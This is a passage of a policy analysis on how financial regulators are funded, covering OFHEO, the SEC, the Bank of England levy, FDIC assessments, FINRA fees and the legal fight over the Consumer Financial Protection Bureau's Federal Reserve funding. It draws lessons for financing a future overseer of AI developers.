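*Insulating Agencies* (2010), by the legal scholar Rachel Barkow, provides the general theory behind this reply. It covers agencies that protect the general public against intense pressure from one side, as in consumer protection. Such an agency's benefits are spread over millions of people who hardly notice them, while a few firms bear the costs and have good reason to fight. Barkow argues that the usual marks of independence, such as protecting an agency's head from dismissal, may matter less here than other design features. This reasoning extends to budgets, because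 a firm that would lose a public debate about weakening its overseer may do better in a quiet one about the overseer's funding.

Wall gives two further reasons for doubting that legislators will set a supervisor's budget well. The first is that they tend to wait for complaints from constituents and lobbyists instead of reviewing every agency themselves. Political scientists have defended this as efficient because serious problems usually hurt somebody who will speak up. But bank examinations are confidential. A bank that dislikes its examiner's findings can complain to a senator, while the depositors the examiner is protecting don't know there is anything to defend. An overseer that examined AI developers' trade secrets would have the same problem.

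Wall's other reason is that money saved on supervision can go to tax cuts or other spending this year, while the cost of a failed bank may come many years later, under a different Congress.

### OFHEO, which two companies paid for and Congress controlled

The best-known test of the reply is the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which Congress created in 1992 to make sure that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac didn't fail. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are shareholder-owned companies with charters from Congress. They buy mortgages from lenders, which gives the lenders cash to make more loans. Investors assumed that the government would rescue the two companies if they failed. The General Accounting Office told Congress in *Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2004) that the companies paid OFHEO's entire cost, but that OFHEO could collect their fees only when an appropriations act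 allowed it, and only up to the amount in the act.

The law professor Jeff Sovern quotes an account by Gretchen Morgenson and Joshua Rosner that says Fannie Mae lobbied for its regulator, OFHEO, to be funded through yearly appropriations because the company's chief executive knew he could work on the congressional subcommittees behind the scenes. OFHEO later concluded that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had also tried to keep the agency poorly funded.

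The arrangement removed the usual reason to limit an agency's budget, which is to save taxpayers money. Cutting OFHEO's budget saved money only for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

For 2001 the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, asked for $25.8 million and got $22.0 million. In its 2003 budget request, OFHEO reported that the shortfall had forced it to delay a computer system for its examiners and put less into another that monitored the two companies. The companies then held or guaranteed $2.6 trillion of mortgages, so their supervision cost them less than a cent per $1,000 of mortgages. At a later U.S. House hearing, a speaker estimated that two commercial banks of their size would have owed almost $70 million under the national bank regulator's fee formula.

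Freddie Mac's accounting scandal broke in 2003. In January 2004, OFHEO's director, Armando Falcon, told a House subcommittee that stopgap budgets were preventing him from hiring examiners and accountants, according to Government Executive's *Home financing oversight agency warns of effects of budget delays* (2004). Falcon reportedly said that he would have had 60 examiners instead of 10 to 15 if OFHEO had been funded like a bank regulator. He had an obvious interest in blaming the budget, but the delay was real, and it required no lobbying because Congress had not finished its work on the budget.

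The Fannie Mae case then provided direct evidence of industry pressure through the budget. OFHEO began a special examination of the company's accounts in 2004 and found that managers had manipulated earnings to increase their bonuses. OFHEO (2006) reported that senior managers had also told the company's lobbyists to get language into an appropriations bill that would cut the agency's funding until its director was replaced. Some caution is reasonable because OFHEO was the target, but Wall notes that the Washington Post reported in 2004 on a proposal to withhold part of the agency's funding until its director resigned.

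The attempt did not starve OFHEO. Its budget requests and OFHEO's *2006 Performance and Accountability Report* show that it grew quickly after the scandals:

| Fiscal year | Money Congress allowed, $ million | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 22.0 | 105 |
| 2002 | 27.0 | 118 (planned) |
| 2005 | 64.2 | 198 |
| 2006 | 60.0 | 224 |

The figure for 2005 includes an extra $5 million for the special examination. Supporters of appropriations can reasonably say that the elected legislature noticed the problem and paid to fix it. But it did so only after the scandals had become public, which is too late if the overseer is meant to prevent them.

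Lack of money was also only part of OFHEO's weakness. It received all the money it requested for 2002, yet its examination that year gave Freddie Mac high marks for governance and internal controls. An outside auditor found the accounting problems first. Michael Oxley, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee and supported a larger budget, asked where OFHEO had been. The failure may be partly because an agency used to refusals asks for too little. But Congress had also given OFHEO weak powers. The law required the two companies to hold only about half the capital that large banks needed to count as well capitalised, and OFHEO could not change this by hiring more people.

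OFHEO repeatedly tried to leave the appropriations process. Even with the Bush administration's support, it met stiff opposition, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OFHEO Facing Opposition in Bid to be Removed From Appropriations Process*. This supports Bagley's objection to Barkow, in *Agency Hygiene*, that restructuring a captured agency may be politically impossible. Congress finally replaced OFHEO in summer 2008 with an agency whose budget needs no congressional approval. The government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that September, and the Treasury eventually put more than $187 billion into them.

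Wall concludes from this history that supervision is likely to be stricter when legislators give up control of the budget. He works for a Reserve Bank, which funds its own supervisory work, but he also gives a counterexample. In the mid-2000s many members of Congress resisted the new international rules known as Basel II, which they feared would let large banks hold less capital. Their resistance delayed the rules, which left American banks with relatively more capital than many foreign rivals when the financial crisis began. Small banks had lobbied against the rules because only large banks could afford the modelling needed to benefit from them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, by contrast, wanted much the same thing from their supervisor, and no powerful group stood to lose if they got it. A yearly vote on the budget is therefore probably most dangerous when the supervised firms are few and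 united.

The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, favoured freeing OFHEO's successor from appropriations so that it could respond quickly to a crisis. But it warned that Congress would lose some oversight, and suggested compensating with regular hearings before the committees that write the agency's governing law.

### The SEC, whose fees follow its budget

The SEC also collects fees that don't give it control of its budget. It charges securities exchanges a fee on sales, set at $27.80 per million dollars in early 2025. By law it must set the rate so that the fees match what Congress has appropriated. The SEC had collected its whole appropriation for 2025 by the middle of May, so it cut the rate to zero. Heavy trading lowers the rate but doesn't increase the SEC's budget, whereas Hungary's bank supervisor earns more when banks grow. In earlier years the SEC often collected more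 than its appropriation, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC*, but it still needed Congress's permission to spend.

Congress did not start the recent cuts at the SEC. It appropriated $2.149 billion for the agency in both 2024 and 2025, but the SEC's staff fell from a peak of about 5,000 to about 4,200 by June 2025, largely because employees accepted the administration's offers of early retirement and buyouts. For 2027 the SEC asked for $1.9 billion, 11% less than it requested the year before, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026). One of the firm's lawyers said that newly registered investment advisers might wait longer for their first examination.

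The House bill would give the SEC about $2 billion, which is $123 million less than in 2026 but $118 million more than the SEC's own leaders wanted. This example therefore gives only limited support to the claim that appropriators underfund overseers, and the budget figures can't show whether financial firms lobbied for the reduction. They do show that the number of inspectors can fall even when a legislature votes for a large budget, if the president's appointees want a smaller agency.

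As with OFHEO, a smaller budget would save taxpayers nothing. The fees would fall too, so the savings would go to people who trade securities.

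## The case for levies on the regulated industry

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid for OFHEO, and people who trade securities pay for the SEC, but in both cases Congress decided how much the agency could spend. Advocates of levies would instead have a permanent law that obliges firms to pay and lets the overseer set its own budget and keep the money. The Bank of England, the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers, all work roughly like this.

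### Why make the firms pay

If taxpayers pay for supervision, they subsidise the firms whose risks make it necessary. A levy puts the cost on those firms, which may then pass some of it on to their customers.

Another version of the argument is that firms should pay because they benefit from the overseer's work. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, used both versions when it designed the Bank of England's levy (*Review of the cash ratio deposit scheme*, 2022). It chose to charge banks and building societies because they can borrow from the Bank, and to charge each in proportion to its size because a larger institution can do more damage to the financial system.

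Which firms pay can depend on which version is used. Investment funds and other firms that aren't banks can also endanger the financial system, and the Bank spends money studying them, but they don't pay the levy. UK Finance, the banks' lobby group, complained in *A response to the HMT and Bank of England Consultations* (2023) that its members were subsidising this work. In the House of Lords, Lord Sharkey asked whether it was fair for such firms to get a "free supervisory ride" (Hansard, *Bank of England Levy (Amount of Levy Payable) Regulations 2024 Debate*, 2024). The government left the question to a later review. An AI overseer would have no loans to offer, so its case for a levy would rest mainly on the harm developers could cause.

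Levy income can also grow with the industry. An industry that doubles in size probably needs more inspectors, and a charge on its revenue automatically brings in more money, while an appropriation stays the same until the legislature's next vote. A levy under permanent law needs no yearly vote, so a late budget can't delay hiring and a firm's lobbyists have no spending bill to amend.

Levies usually cost firms little. FINRA's operating revenue was $1,616 million in 2025 (FINRA, *2026 Annual Budget Summary*, 2026), about 0.2% of the $776.8 billion its member firms took in that year (InvestmentNews, *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*).

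### How a levy works

The base of a levy is the quantity used to calculate it, such as a bank's deposits or a broker's revenue. It should rise with the amount of oversight a firm needs, and firms shouldn't be able to shrink it just before the overseer measures it. The Bank of England uses average figures for the last three months of the year. UK Finance warned that some banks might time their fundraising to look smaller in those months, but the Bank kept the period, which it already used for another levy.

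The rate is the charge on each unit of the base. An overseer can fix the rate, so that its income rises and falls with the industry. Or it can set its budget and divide the total among the firms, in which case the rate falls when the industry grows. Only a fixed rate provides the automatic growth that advocates promise, but dividing up a budget gives steadier income because the overseer can collect as much in a bad year as in a good one.

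Many levies also have a threshold that exempts small firms. The overseer sends its bills before it knows its exact costs, so it needs a way to correct for collecting too much or too little, usually by adjusting the next bill or paying a refund.

### The Bank of England levy

Each year the Bank of England decides how much it needs for its work on monetary policy and financial stability. It divides that sum among banks and building societies with more than £600 million of eligible liabilities, which are broadly their deposits. The Bank of England uses this formula:

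*A bank's levy = total levy × (the bank's eligible liabilities above £600 million ÷ all payers' eligible liabilities above £600 million)*

The total levy for 2026/27 is £700 million and the payers' combined liabilities above the threshold are £3,418 billion, according to the Bank of England, which makes the rate about 0.02%. A bank with £100 billion of eligible liabilities pays £20.4 million on the £99.4 billion above the threshold.

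At that rate, the £600 million threshold saves every payer about £123,000. A large bank would hardly notice, but a bank with £1 billion of liabilities pays about £82,000 instead of £205,000. A bank that grows just past the threshold owes almost nothing, so it has no reason to stay below it.

Only about half of the levy pays for the Bank's work. The rest covers the cost of leaving its previous funding scheme:

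| Bank of England levy, 2026/27, £ million | Estimate for the year | Correction for the previous year | Total | Bill for a bank with £100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 353 | 4 | 357 | 10.4 |
| Cost of leaving the old scheme | 307 | 36 | 343 | 10.0 |
| Whole levy | 660 | 40 | 700 | 20.4 |

The correction is positive because the Bank collected too little in 2025/26. Its operating costs were slightly more than it had charged for, and interest rates, which drive the cost of leaving the old scheme, were higher than it had assumed. A bank that has just started paying doesn't owe a share of the correction.

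The Bank's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, funds the day-to-day supervision of banks through a separate levy of about £350 million on the firms it supervises.

The banks that pay the levy have no vote on the total. The Bank's board, the Court of Directors, approves the budget, and most of its members are non-executives. The Treasury can comment on a draft, the National Audit Office can examine whether the Bank spends the money well, and governors answer questions from a parliamentary committee. The Treasury also writes the regulations that divide the bill, and has promised to review the whole scheme within five years. For 2026/27 the Bank has limited the growth of its operating budget to inflation, about 3%. But nobody outside the Bank has to approve the yearly amount. The Treasury originally suggested that the Bank consult the payers every year, but the final scheme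 only requires the Bank to notify them.

### Why the Bank stopped living on investments

From 1998 to 2024, the Bank paid for the same work through the cash ratio deposit scheme. Banks had to leave a small share of their deposits with the Bank without earning interest. The Bank used the money to buy UK government bonds (gilts) and spent the income. The banks paid no visible fee, but they gave up the income they could have earned on the money.

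The scheme's income depended on gilt yields. In 2018 the government set it an income target of £169 million a year. To earn that much, the Bank needs £8.5 billion of deposits if gilts yield 2%, and almost £34 billion if they yield 0.5%. If gilts yield nothing, it cannot meet the target with any amount of deposits.

A reform in 2018 was meant to solve this by recalculating the required deposits every six months, so that they rose when yields fell. Yields then fell further than in the government's pessimistic scenario. By June 2021 the formula used a yield of 1.54%, but the Bank's gilts were earning 1.3%. The deposits grew from £7.6 billion after the reform to £12.1 billion, which made the banks' burden hard to predict, and the Bank still did not receive enough income.

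HM Treasury's *Review of the cash ratio deposit scheme* (2021) projected a shortfall of £261 million over five years. About a third came from the Bank's rising costs, which were partly due to new responsibilities, and the rest from low income. The Bank covered the gap from its own capital and reserves. In 2020/21 it paid the Treasury no dividend, for the first time in the available records.

The banks supported the change to a levy. They would get their deposits back, and any bank that invested the money in gilts could earn what the Bank of England had been earning and use it to pay the levy. A bank that earned a higher return would have money left over.

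Leaving the scheme was expensive because interest rates had risen. In March 2024 the Bank converted about £13 billion of deposits into ordinary reserves, on which it pays its main interest rate. It kept the gilts, many of which it had bought when yields were low. In 2026/27 it expects to pay £431 million in interest on the reserves and earn £124 million on the gilts, and the levy recovers the £307 million difference. Banks as a group are therefore handing back part of the interest the Bank pays them. The levy will shrink as the gilts mature. It would also fall if interest rates dropped far enough for the gilts to earn more than the reserves cost.

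The Bank's experience shows the risk of funding an overseer mainly from an endowment, a permanent pool of investments whose returns pay for its work. An endowment would free an AI overseer from both the legislature and the developers, but the overseer's income would depend on the markets and could fall while its costs rose. The Bank had capital to fall back on, but a new agency might have to dismiss staff or spend the endowment itself.

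The Bank of England also shows that a central bank can fund itself without seigniorage. The British government has long taken the profits from banknotes, so the Bank couldn't use them to cover a funding shortfall. Levies and fees, including a fee for managing the notes, now cover about 97% of its operating costs, and charges to its banking customers cover the rest.

### FDIC assessments

The FDIC insures deposits at American banks and supervises many of those banks. It charges each bank a rate multiplied by an assessment base, which is roughly the bank's total assets minus its capital. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets that have had insurance for at least five years pay a starting rate of 0.05 to 0.32 percent a year, according to Summers, a risk specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Such a bank with a base of $1 billion would pay between $500,000 and $3.2 million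 a year, before an adjustment for certain debts.

A bank's rate within that range depends on its finances and on the ratings its supervisors give it. These rates follow the principle that firms should pay for the risk they create. The Bank of England levy follows it less closely, because a cautious British bank pays as much as a reckless one of the same size. The rates also give a bank a reason to become safer.

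Most of what banks pay the FDIC in assessments funds deposit insurance rather than oversight. In the last quarter of 2025 the FDIC collected $3.0 billion in assessments and spent $0.6 billion on operations. The rest helps build the fund that repays depositors when banks fail. Assessment rates are therefore a poor guide to what supervision costs, and an AI overseer that didn't also insure against accidents would need much less.

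The FDIC adjusts its rates to the health of its deposit insurance fund. It raised them by 2 basis points from 2023 to bring the fund up to the legal minimum of 1.35% of insured deposits, according to FDIC's *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates*. The fund had reached 1.48% by the middle of 2026, according to Compliance Alliance. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to reverse the increase for small banks and cut large banks' starting rates by 1 basis point, even though the increase was also supposed to help the fund towards a long-term goal of 2%. Large banks could earn a further discount of up to 1 basis point by preparing for their own failure, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

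The FDIC also corrects its charges when its estimates change. After the bank failures of 2023, it imposed a special assessment to recover its losses, although it did not yet know their final size. In December 2025 the FDIC (2025) cut the rate for the eighth quarterly payment from 3.36 to 2.97 basis points to avoid collecting too much. If it still collects more than it lost, it will deduct the excess from the banks' regular assessments.

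A levy can only raise what the law allows. For almost ten years, a statute stopped the FDIC from charging strong, highly rated banks once its fund had reached a certain level. According to the FDIC, more than 95% of insured banks paid nothing until Congress changed the law in 2006. Throughout that period, a bank that kept its good rating could take in new insured deposits without paying to insure them.

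The FDIC's board sets the agency's operating budget without a vote by Congress, with one exception. The money for the inspector general, who investigates the agency, comes from the insurance fund, but Congress decides the amount (Gentry, 2025, *Proposed 2026 FDIC Operating Budget*). This gives the investigators some protection from the officials they investigate.

Levies protected the FDIC from cuts in a yearly appropriations bill, but not from pressure by the executive. Its board cut spending by 16.4% for 2026, to $2.49 billion, and reduced authorised staff from 6,723 to 5,386. The cuts followed White House demands for a smaller workforce, according to RegReport's *DOGE cuts to FDIC workforce live on in ’26 operating budget* (2025).

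### FINRA's fees and surpluses

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means that the firms it polices are also its members. It oversees about 3,200 of them under the supervision of the SEC, and boasts that it uses no taxpayers' money. For 2026 it expects operating revenue of $1,623 million:

- $1,089 million from regulatory fees, mainly on each firm's revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff;
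- $420 million from fees for particular services, such as registrations and qualification exams;
- $114 million from contracts, mostly to police markets for stock exchanges.

FINRA fixes its rates in advance, so its income depends on how the industry is doing. Between 2021 and 2025, its members' revenue nearly doubled, while FINRA's own operating revenue rose by only about 40%, even with some fee increases.

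Fixed rates also make income hard to predict. In 2024 FINRA expected its costs to exceed its revenue, and its board approved a series of fee increases. Trading then boomed, and FINRA returned $50 million of its 2024 fees and $100 million of its 2025 fees to its members. Its board has discussed reducing or postponing the increases still scheduled through 2029, according to The Wealth Advisor's *FINRA Is Weighing The Decision To Scale Back*.

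In a slump, FINRA can draw on the kind of reserves that Quintyn and Taylor recommend. The reserves originally came from the sale of the Nasdaq stock exchange, and FINRA's board wants to keep them at no less than a year's spending.

FINRA keeps fines out of its budget. It sets no target for them, doesn't consider them when setting pay, and may spend them only on listed purposes, such as educating investors, with the approval of its board or the board's finance committee. Without such rules, an overseer short of money would have a reason to punish firms more often or more heavily than they deserved.

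Higher income has not meant more staff. FINRA budgeted for 4,382 employees in 2025 and 3,812 in 2026, a cut of 13%, while it expected to add $165 million to its reserves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges the national banks it supervises, and its surplus is also growing. It will cut its main assessment rates by 25% for 2027, partly to slow that growth and partly to attract new banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC to Cut Bank Assessment Rates by 25 Percent for 2027* (2026).

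Both bodies say they have become more efficient, and a non-profit regulator with more money than it needs has good reason to return the excess. But the refunds and rate cuts weaken the claim that levies let oversight grow with the industry, because even when a levy raises enough money for more inspectors, the overseer's leaders must choose to hire them.

### Industry seats on the board

FINRA's members also help to run it. Its board, which includes representatives of member firms and the public, approves the budget and all fee changes. Members sit on advisory committees, and their representatives can help to judge some disciplinary cases, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). FINRA defends this as a way to use the industry's expertise. As a check, FINRA must file every fee change with the SEC, which publishes the filings for public comment and also examines FINRA's budget,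 governance and pay.

These seats give firms influence regardless of who funds the regulator, much as electing directors of the Fed's Reserve Banks gives banks influence there. British banks pay the Bank of England levy but don't get a vote on the Bank's budget. FINRA's members both pay its fees and have seats on its board, so the board that approved $150 million in rebates included people from the firms that stood to receive them. The Bank of England also returns money when it collects too much, but through a published correction to the next year's bill, which the payers don't vote on.

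## Does money outside the budget keep politicians out?

A levy or a share of central bank income frees an overseer from the yearly vote on its budget. But politicians can still change the law that provides the money, or appoint a head who doesn't want it. Both have happened to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in May 2024, but less than nine months later the bureau's head requested no money from the Fed.

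### The quarterly draw and its cap

Each quarter, the bureau's director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, taking into account any money left over. The Fed's Board of Governors must then transfer that amount from the "combined earnings of the Federal Reserve System". The appropriations committees in Congress may not review the money. If the bureau needs more than its yearly limit allows, the director reports this to the president and Congress and can ask for an appropriation. Congress intended such appropriations only as a backstop.

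In July 2025 Congress lowered the yearly limit on what the bureau can take from the Fed from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's inflation-adjusted 2009 operating expenses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the lower limit had applied in fiscal year 2022, the bureau could have taken at most about $398 million instead of the $641.5 million it took.

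Permanent funding didn't prevent Congress from cutting the bureau's budget, but it meant Congress had to pass a law to do so. That requirement is a fairly strong safeguard under a divided government, but in 2025 one party held both chambers and the presidency. Permanent funding now makes the cut harder to reverse, because a later Congress would need another law to restore the old limit, whereas it could raise a yearly appropriation in its next budget.

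### A director who asked for nothing

President Trump named Russell Vought acting director of the bureau on February 7, 2025. Vought also ran the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending. The next day he asked the Fed for $0 for the quarter from April to June, because he judged that the bureau's reserves were enough to fund it.

Reserves are supposed to protect an overseer in years when money is short, which is why Quintyn and Taylor recommend them. In this case, a hostile director used the bureau's reserves as a reason to turn down new money. Once the bureau had spent them, it would have no reserves to draw on if he refused again.

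Vought also told the staff to stop work, cancelled contracts and closed the headquarters, according to a lawsuit by a staff union and several nonprofit groups. In March 2025, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the bureau to keep operating while that case continued. In October, Vought said on a talk show that he was working to "close down the agency" and expected to succeed within a few months.

By November the reserves were nearly gone. Vought asked the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that interprets the law for the executive branch, whether the bureau could take money from the Fed while the Fed was making losses. *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025), the office's memo of November 7, concluded that it could not. The bureau's lawyers then told Jackson that it would run out of money in early 2026, and Vought reported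 the shortfall to the president and Congress. Only a new appropriation could have filled the gap, and that would have returned the bureau to the appropriations process from which Congress had removed it.

### The case for reading "earnings" as profits

The memo's argument had circulated in conservative legal circles since the Fed began making losses, according to Fortune (2025). Hal Scott, an emeritus professor at Harvard Law School, published a version of it days after the Supreme Court's decision. Several companies that the bureau was suing soon asked judges to dismiss their cases on the same grounds, arguing that the bureau's funding was unlawful.

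The bureau replied in 2024 that "combined earnings" meant the Fed's income. Two courts decided that they wouldn't have to dismiss the cases even if the funding was unlawful, and none of the courts examined the phrase in detail. Under Vought, the bureau adopted the view of the firms it had been suing.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Fed's earnings are its profits, meaning its revenue minus the interest it pays. Financial dictionaries often define earnings as profit, and a company's "earnings per share" are its profit per share. A shop makes a profit if its revenue exceeds the cost of the goods it sells. The office reasons that the equivalent cost for a bank is the interest it pays to depositors. Salaries and other operating expenses are subtracted later.

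The memo then compares the wording of different laws. The Federal Reserve Act uses "net earnings" for what remains after operating expenses. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the bureau, uses "revenues" in other sections. If Congress meant different things by "revenues," "earnings" and "net earnings," then "earnings" must fall between the other two, and profit before operating expenses is the only measure that fits.

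The bill's history also gives the memo some support. The House of Representatives proposed to pay the bureau 10% of the Fed's total expenses, without naming a source for the money. Congress chose the Senate's version, which named the combined earnings as the source. The Office of Legal Counsel infers that Congress meant to limit the bureau to money the Fed had made. It adds that the Fed's profits must have looked attractive at the time, because they were about $57 billion in 2009.

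Applied to the Federal Reserve accounts, the memo's definition gives very different results in two consecutive years:

| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (interest and other income) | 80.21 | 84.98 |
| Interest paid | 89.05 | 65.37 |
| "Earnings" as the memo defines them | −8.84 | 19.61 |

By this measure, the Fed had no money to give the bureau in the first half of 2025. A year later, it had almost ninety times the $221 million it transferred.

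### The case for reading it as revenue

Jackson rejected the memo on December 30 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025). She reasoned that "earnings" ordinarily means the money someone earns, such as wages, before paying any bills. Congress wrote "net earnings" in the Federal Reserve Act when it wanted expenses subtracted, but left out "net" in the bureau's funding law.

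She also objected that the memo subtracts interest but no other expense. She wrote that Vought's lawyers could not point to any dictionary, accounting principle or business practice that supported this. That seems a little harsh, because the memo cites four large banks whose accounts include a similar figure under various labels. But a director who followed the memo would have to plan the bureau's budget around a figure that the Fed doesn't publish for itself.

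The Fed's own conduct also counted against the memo. It had been making losses since 2022 but had kept paying the bureau. Jerome Powell, then its chairman, told a Senate committee in February 2025 that the Fed had studied the question carefully and concluded that the law required it to pay.

Jackson also saw a danger for monetary policy. If the cost of raising interest rates could wipe out the bureau's funding, the Fed might have to choose between controlling inflation and keeping the bureau open.

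Judge Edward Davila reached the same conclusion in a separate case in California in March 2026. He added that the memo's reading would probably deprive the bureau of money during economic upheaval, when consumers need it most. But by the memo's figures, the Fed's profits rose during the financial crisis, from about $39 billion in 2008 to $57 billion in 2009. Its recent losses came from raising interest rates to fight inflation, so the bureau would have been at risk in an inflationary period but probably not in a banking crisis.

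The judges' reading seems stronger. The Dodd-Frank Act itself also uses "earnings" for money received with nothing subtracted, as when it lets Reserve Banks "pay earnings" on the balances they hold. This weakens the memo's best argument, that three terms should have three meanings. Davila thought the other sections of the law gave some support to both sides and little guidance overall, so he relied more on the law's purpose. A Senate committee had written that a financial regulator needed assured funding outside the appropriations process, and it would be odd to pursue that aim by tying the bureau's budget to the Fed's interest costs.

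Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that Judge Jackson's reading creates a serious problem under the Constitution's Appropriations Clause. That objection is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's 2024 decision, which required only that a law identify a source of public money and a purpose. The Fed's revenue is as easy to identify as its profits, and the yearly limit applies either way.

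### Three rulings against the refusal

Jackson's ruling clarified her earlier order to keep the bureau running. The bureau couldn't obey that order without money, so Vought had to ask the Fed for it. He did so on January 9, 2026, and the Fed paid.

Three nonprofit organisations had brought the California case, which also raised the question of who has to act first. The law says the director determines the amount and the Fed transfers it, but it doesn't say the director must send a request. Vought's lawyers argued that he had done his part by determining the amount and telling Congress. They said he had never refused to give the Fed this information, because the Fed hadn't asked for it.

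Davila ruled that the director has to ask the Fed for money, since it is the director's job to keep the bureau running, and every director before Vought had done so. He also ruled that the director has no authority to decide whether the Fed has earnings. Vought's refusal to ask would therefore fail even if the memo were right about the meaning of "earnings", because only the Fed could say that it had no money to give.

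The government told Davila that he no longer needed to decide the case because the Fed seemed to be making profits again. It based this on a fall of about 0.05% in the Fed's accumulated losses, the deferred asset, from $243.82 billion in early November to $243.70 billion. Davila decided the case anyway, because Vought's lawyers still maintained that Vought could refuse to request money whenever the Fed was unprofitable. On their theory, a change that small could help decide whether the bureau had any lawful source of funds.

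More than twenty states had sued in Oregon. On September 25, 2026, Judge Ann Aiken agreed with the other two judges on the duty to ask and the meaning of "earnings", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*. She also held that Vought's refusal to ask violated the separation of powers because it frustrated a funding system that Congress had lawfully created.

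The Oregon docket listed no notice of appeal as of November 10, 2026, but an appeal is still possible. *Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit*, from the Office of the Attorney General of Maryland, describes the ruling as largely resolving the case "pending appeal". All three decisions on the meaning of "earnings" came from trial courts, so higher courts can overrule them.

### How much to ask for

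The rulings brought the money back, but in smaller amounts. The Federal Reserve accounts give the bureau's funding for the second quarter and the first half of each year, and subtraction gives the first quarter:

| Quarter | Transfer to the bureau, $ million |
|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 245 |
| April to June 2025 | 0 |
| January to March 2026 | 145 |
| April to June 2026 | 76 |

At the pace of the last quarter, the bureau would get about $304 million a year, less than half of what it took in 2022. The lower cap may explain some of the reduction, but some is probably the director's choice. In November 2025 Vought put the bureau's needs for the fiscal year at $279.6 million. In a footnote he put them at $677.5 million if the bureau ran at the level of the old cap, which he said Jackson's order required. Jackson noted that he had not explained the difference.

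The courts have mostly left this choice to the director. Davila ordered the bureau's leaders to keep requesting whatever the director determines to be reasonably necessary, and Aiken's ruling also refers to the amount the director has determined. A judge can see that the bureau can't perform its legal duties without money, but would find it much harder to say whether it needs $300 million or $600 million. A director who wants a weak bureau therefore takes less legal risk by asking for too little than by refusing to ask.

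The House's rejected proposal would have avoided part of this problem, because the Fed would have paid the bureau a fixed percentage automatically, even without a willing director. But the amount would not have depended on the bureau's needs, and a hostile director could still have left the money unspent.

Unlike the Fed, which keeps receiving income unless Congress acts to stop it, the bureau gets money only if its director asks for it. Congress had protected the bureau from losing its funding because legislators didn't vote for it, but hadn't expected that a director might not request the money.

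### Staff who could not work

A director can also weaken an overseer without changing its income. In April 2025, less than a week after an appeals court suspended parts of Jackson's order, Vought tried to dismiss nearly 90% of the bureau's employees. Jackson and the appeals court stopped the dismissals, but the bureau kept many employees on administrative leave and did not let them work.

The legal protection for these jobs has been uncertain. In August 2025, an appeals court panel threw out Jackson's order because it thought judges had no authority to review a decision to shut the bureau down. The full court set that ruling aside in December. In June 2026 it upheld her order and blocked the dismissal of nearly two-thirds of the staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The court also declined to immediately approve a plan to lay off about half of the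 remaining employees and left a trial judge to review it first, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

The SEC and the FDIC have also lost staff without running out of money. The intention was more obvious at the bureau because Vought had announced it publicly.

### Who can sue over an overseer's budget

The bureau survived 2025 largely because outsiders went to court. They could do so because Congress had given the bureau specific duties. In the United States, people who sue an agency have to show that its conduct harms them, and disapproving of what it does isn't enough.

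The nonprofit groups in California relied on information that the law requires the bureau to provide. The bureau must help publish data on mortgage lending. One of the groups used this data to study how banks treat different neighbourhoods, and another used it to run its own data service. The bureau must also collect consumers' complaints and report on them. Davila accepted that the bureau would probably stop this work without money, and that the groups would lose information they were legally entitled to.

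Jackson's order also relied on the bureau's specific legal duties. It must run a toll-free telephone number and a database for complaints, and have an official who helps people with private student loans. Vought could describe a general reduction in activity as a change of priorities, but he couldn't easily explain how the bureau would perform these duties without staff.

If an overseer's work is mostly confidential inspections, fewer people would probably be able to defend it in court. A bank's depositors have no right to see the examiners' report, so they would struggle to show what they had lost when the examinations stopped. People trying to defend an AI overseer would have the same difficulty if it kept all its test results secret. A legal duty to publish some results would give researchers and the public a reason to sue if the overseer's head let the money run out.

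Lawsuits are still a slow and uncertain defence. Jackson ruled only weeks before the bureau expected to run out of money, and for most of 2025 many of its staff could not do their normal work. Her order kept the complaint system open, but no court told the bureau how many firms to investigate.

### When Congress misses its deadline

Money outside the budget is much better protection against a government shutdown. If Congress hasn't passed a spending law by the deadline, as happened in October 2025, agencies that depend on yearly appropriations have to stop most of their work. The SEC is one of these agencies, even though it collects fees.

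The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency can spend what banks pay them without a yearly vote in Congress, so their examiners can keep working in a shutdown. The bureau's staff can too, if the director has drawn enough money beforehand. Like the SEC, these agencies oversee financial firms and cover their costs without a direct charge to taxpayers, so the SEC's weakness comes only from needing Congress's permission to spend.

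This protection would matter a good deal to an overseer of AI developers. The firms would keep training and releasing systems during a shutdown, and an inspector returning after several weeks might have missed the tests that should have come before a release. A levy under permanent law would prevent this gap, though it wouldn't stop a president from appointing a hostile head.

### The power to dismiss the person who asks

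Congress foresaw that the White House might try to control the bureau's budget, so it wrote into the law that the director need not consult the head of OMB about the bureau's financial plans or get that person's approval for them. President Trump made the clause irrelevant by giving both jobs to Vought. Jackson remarked that the clause offers little independence when one person has held both posts for more than ten months.

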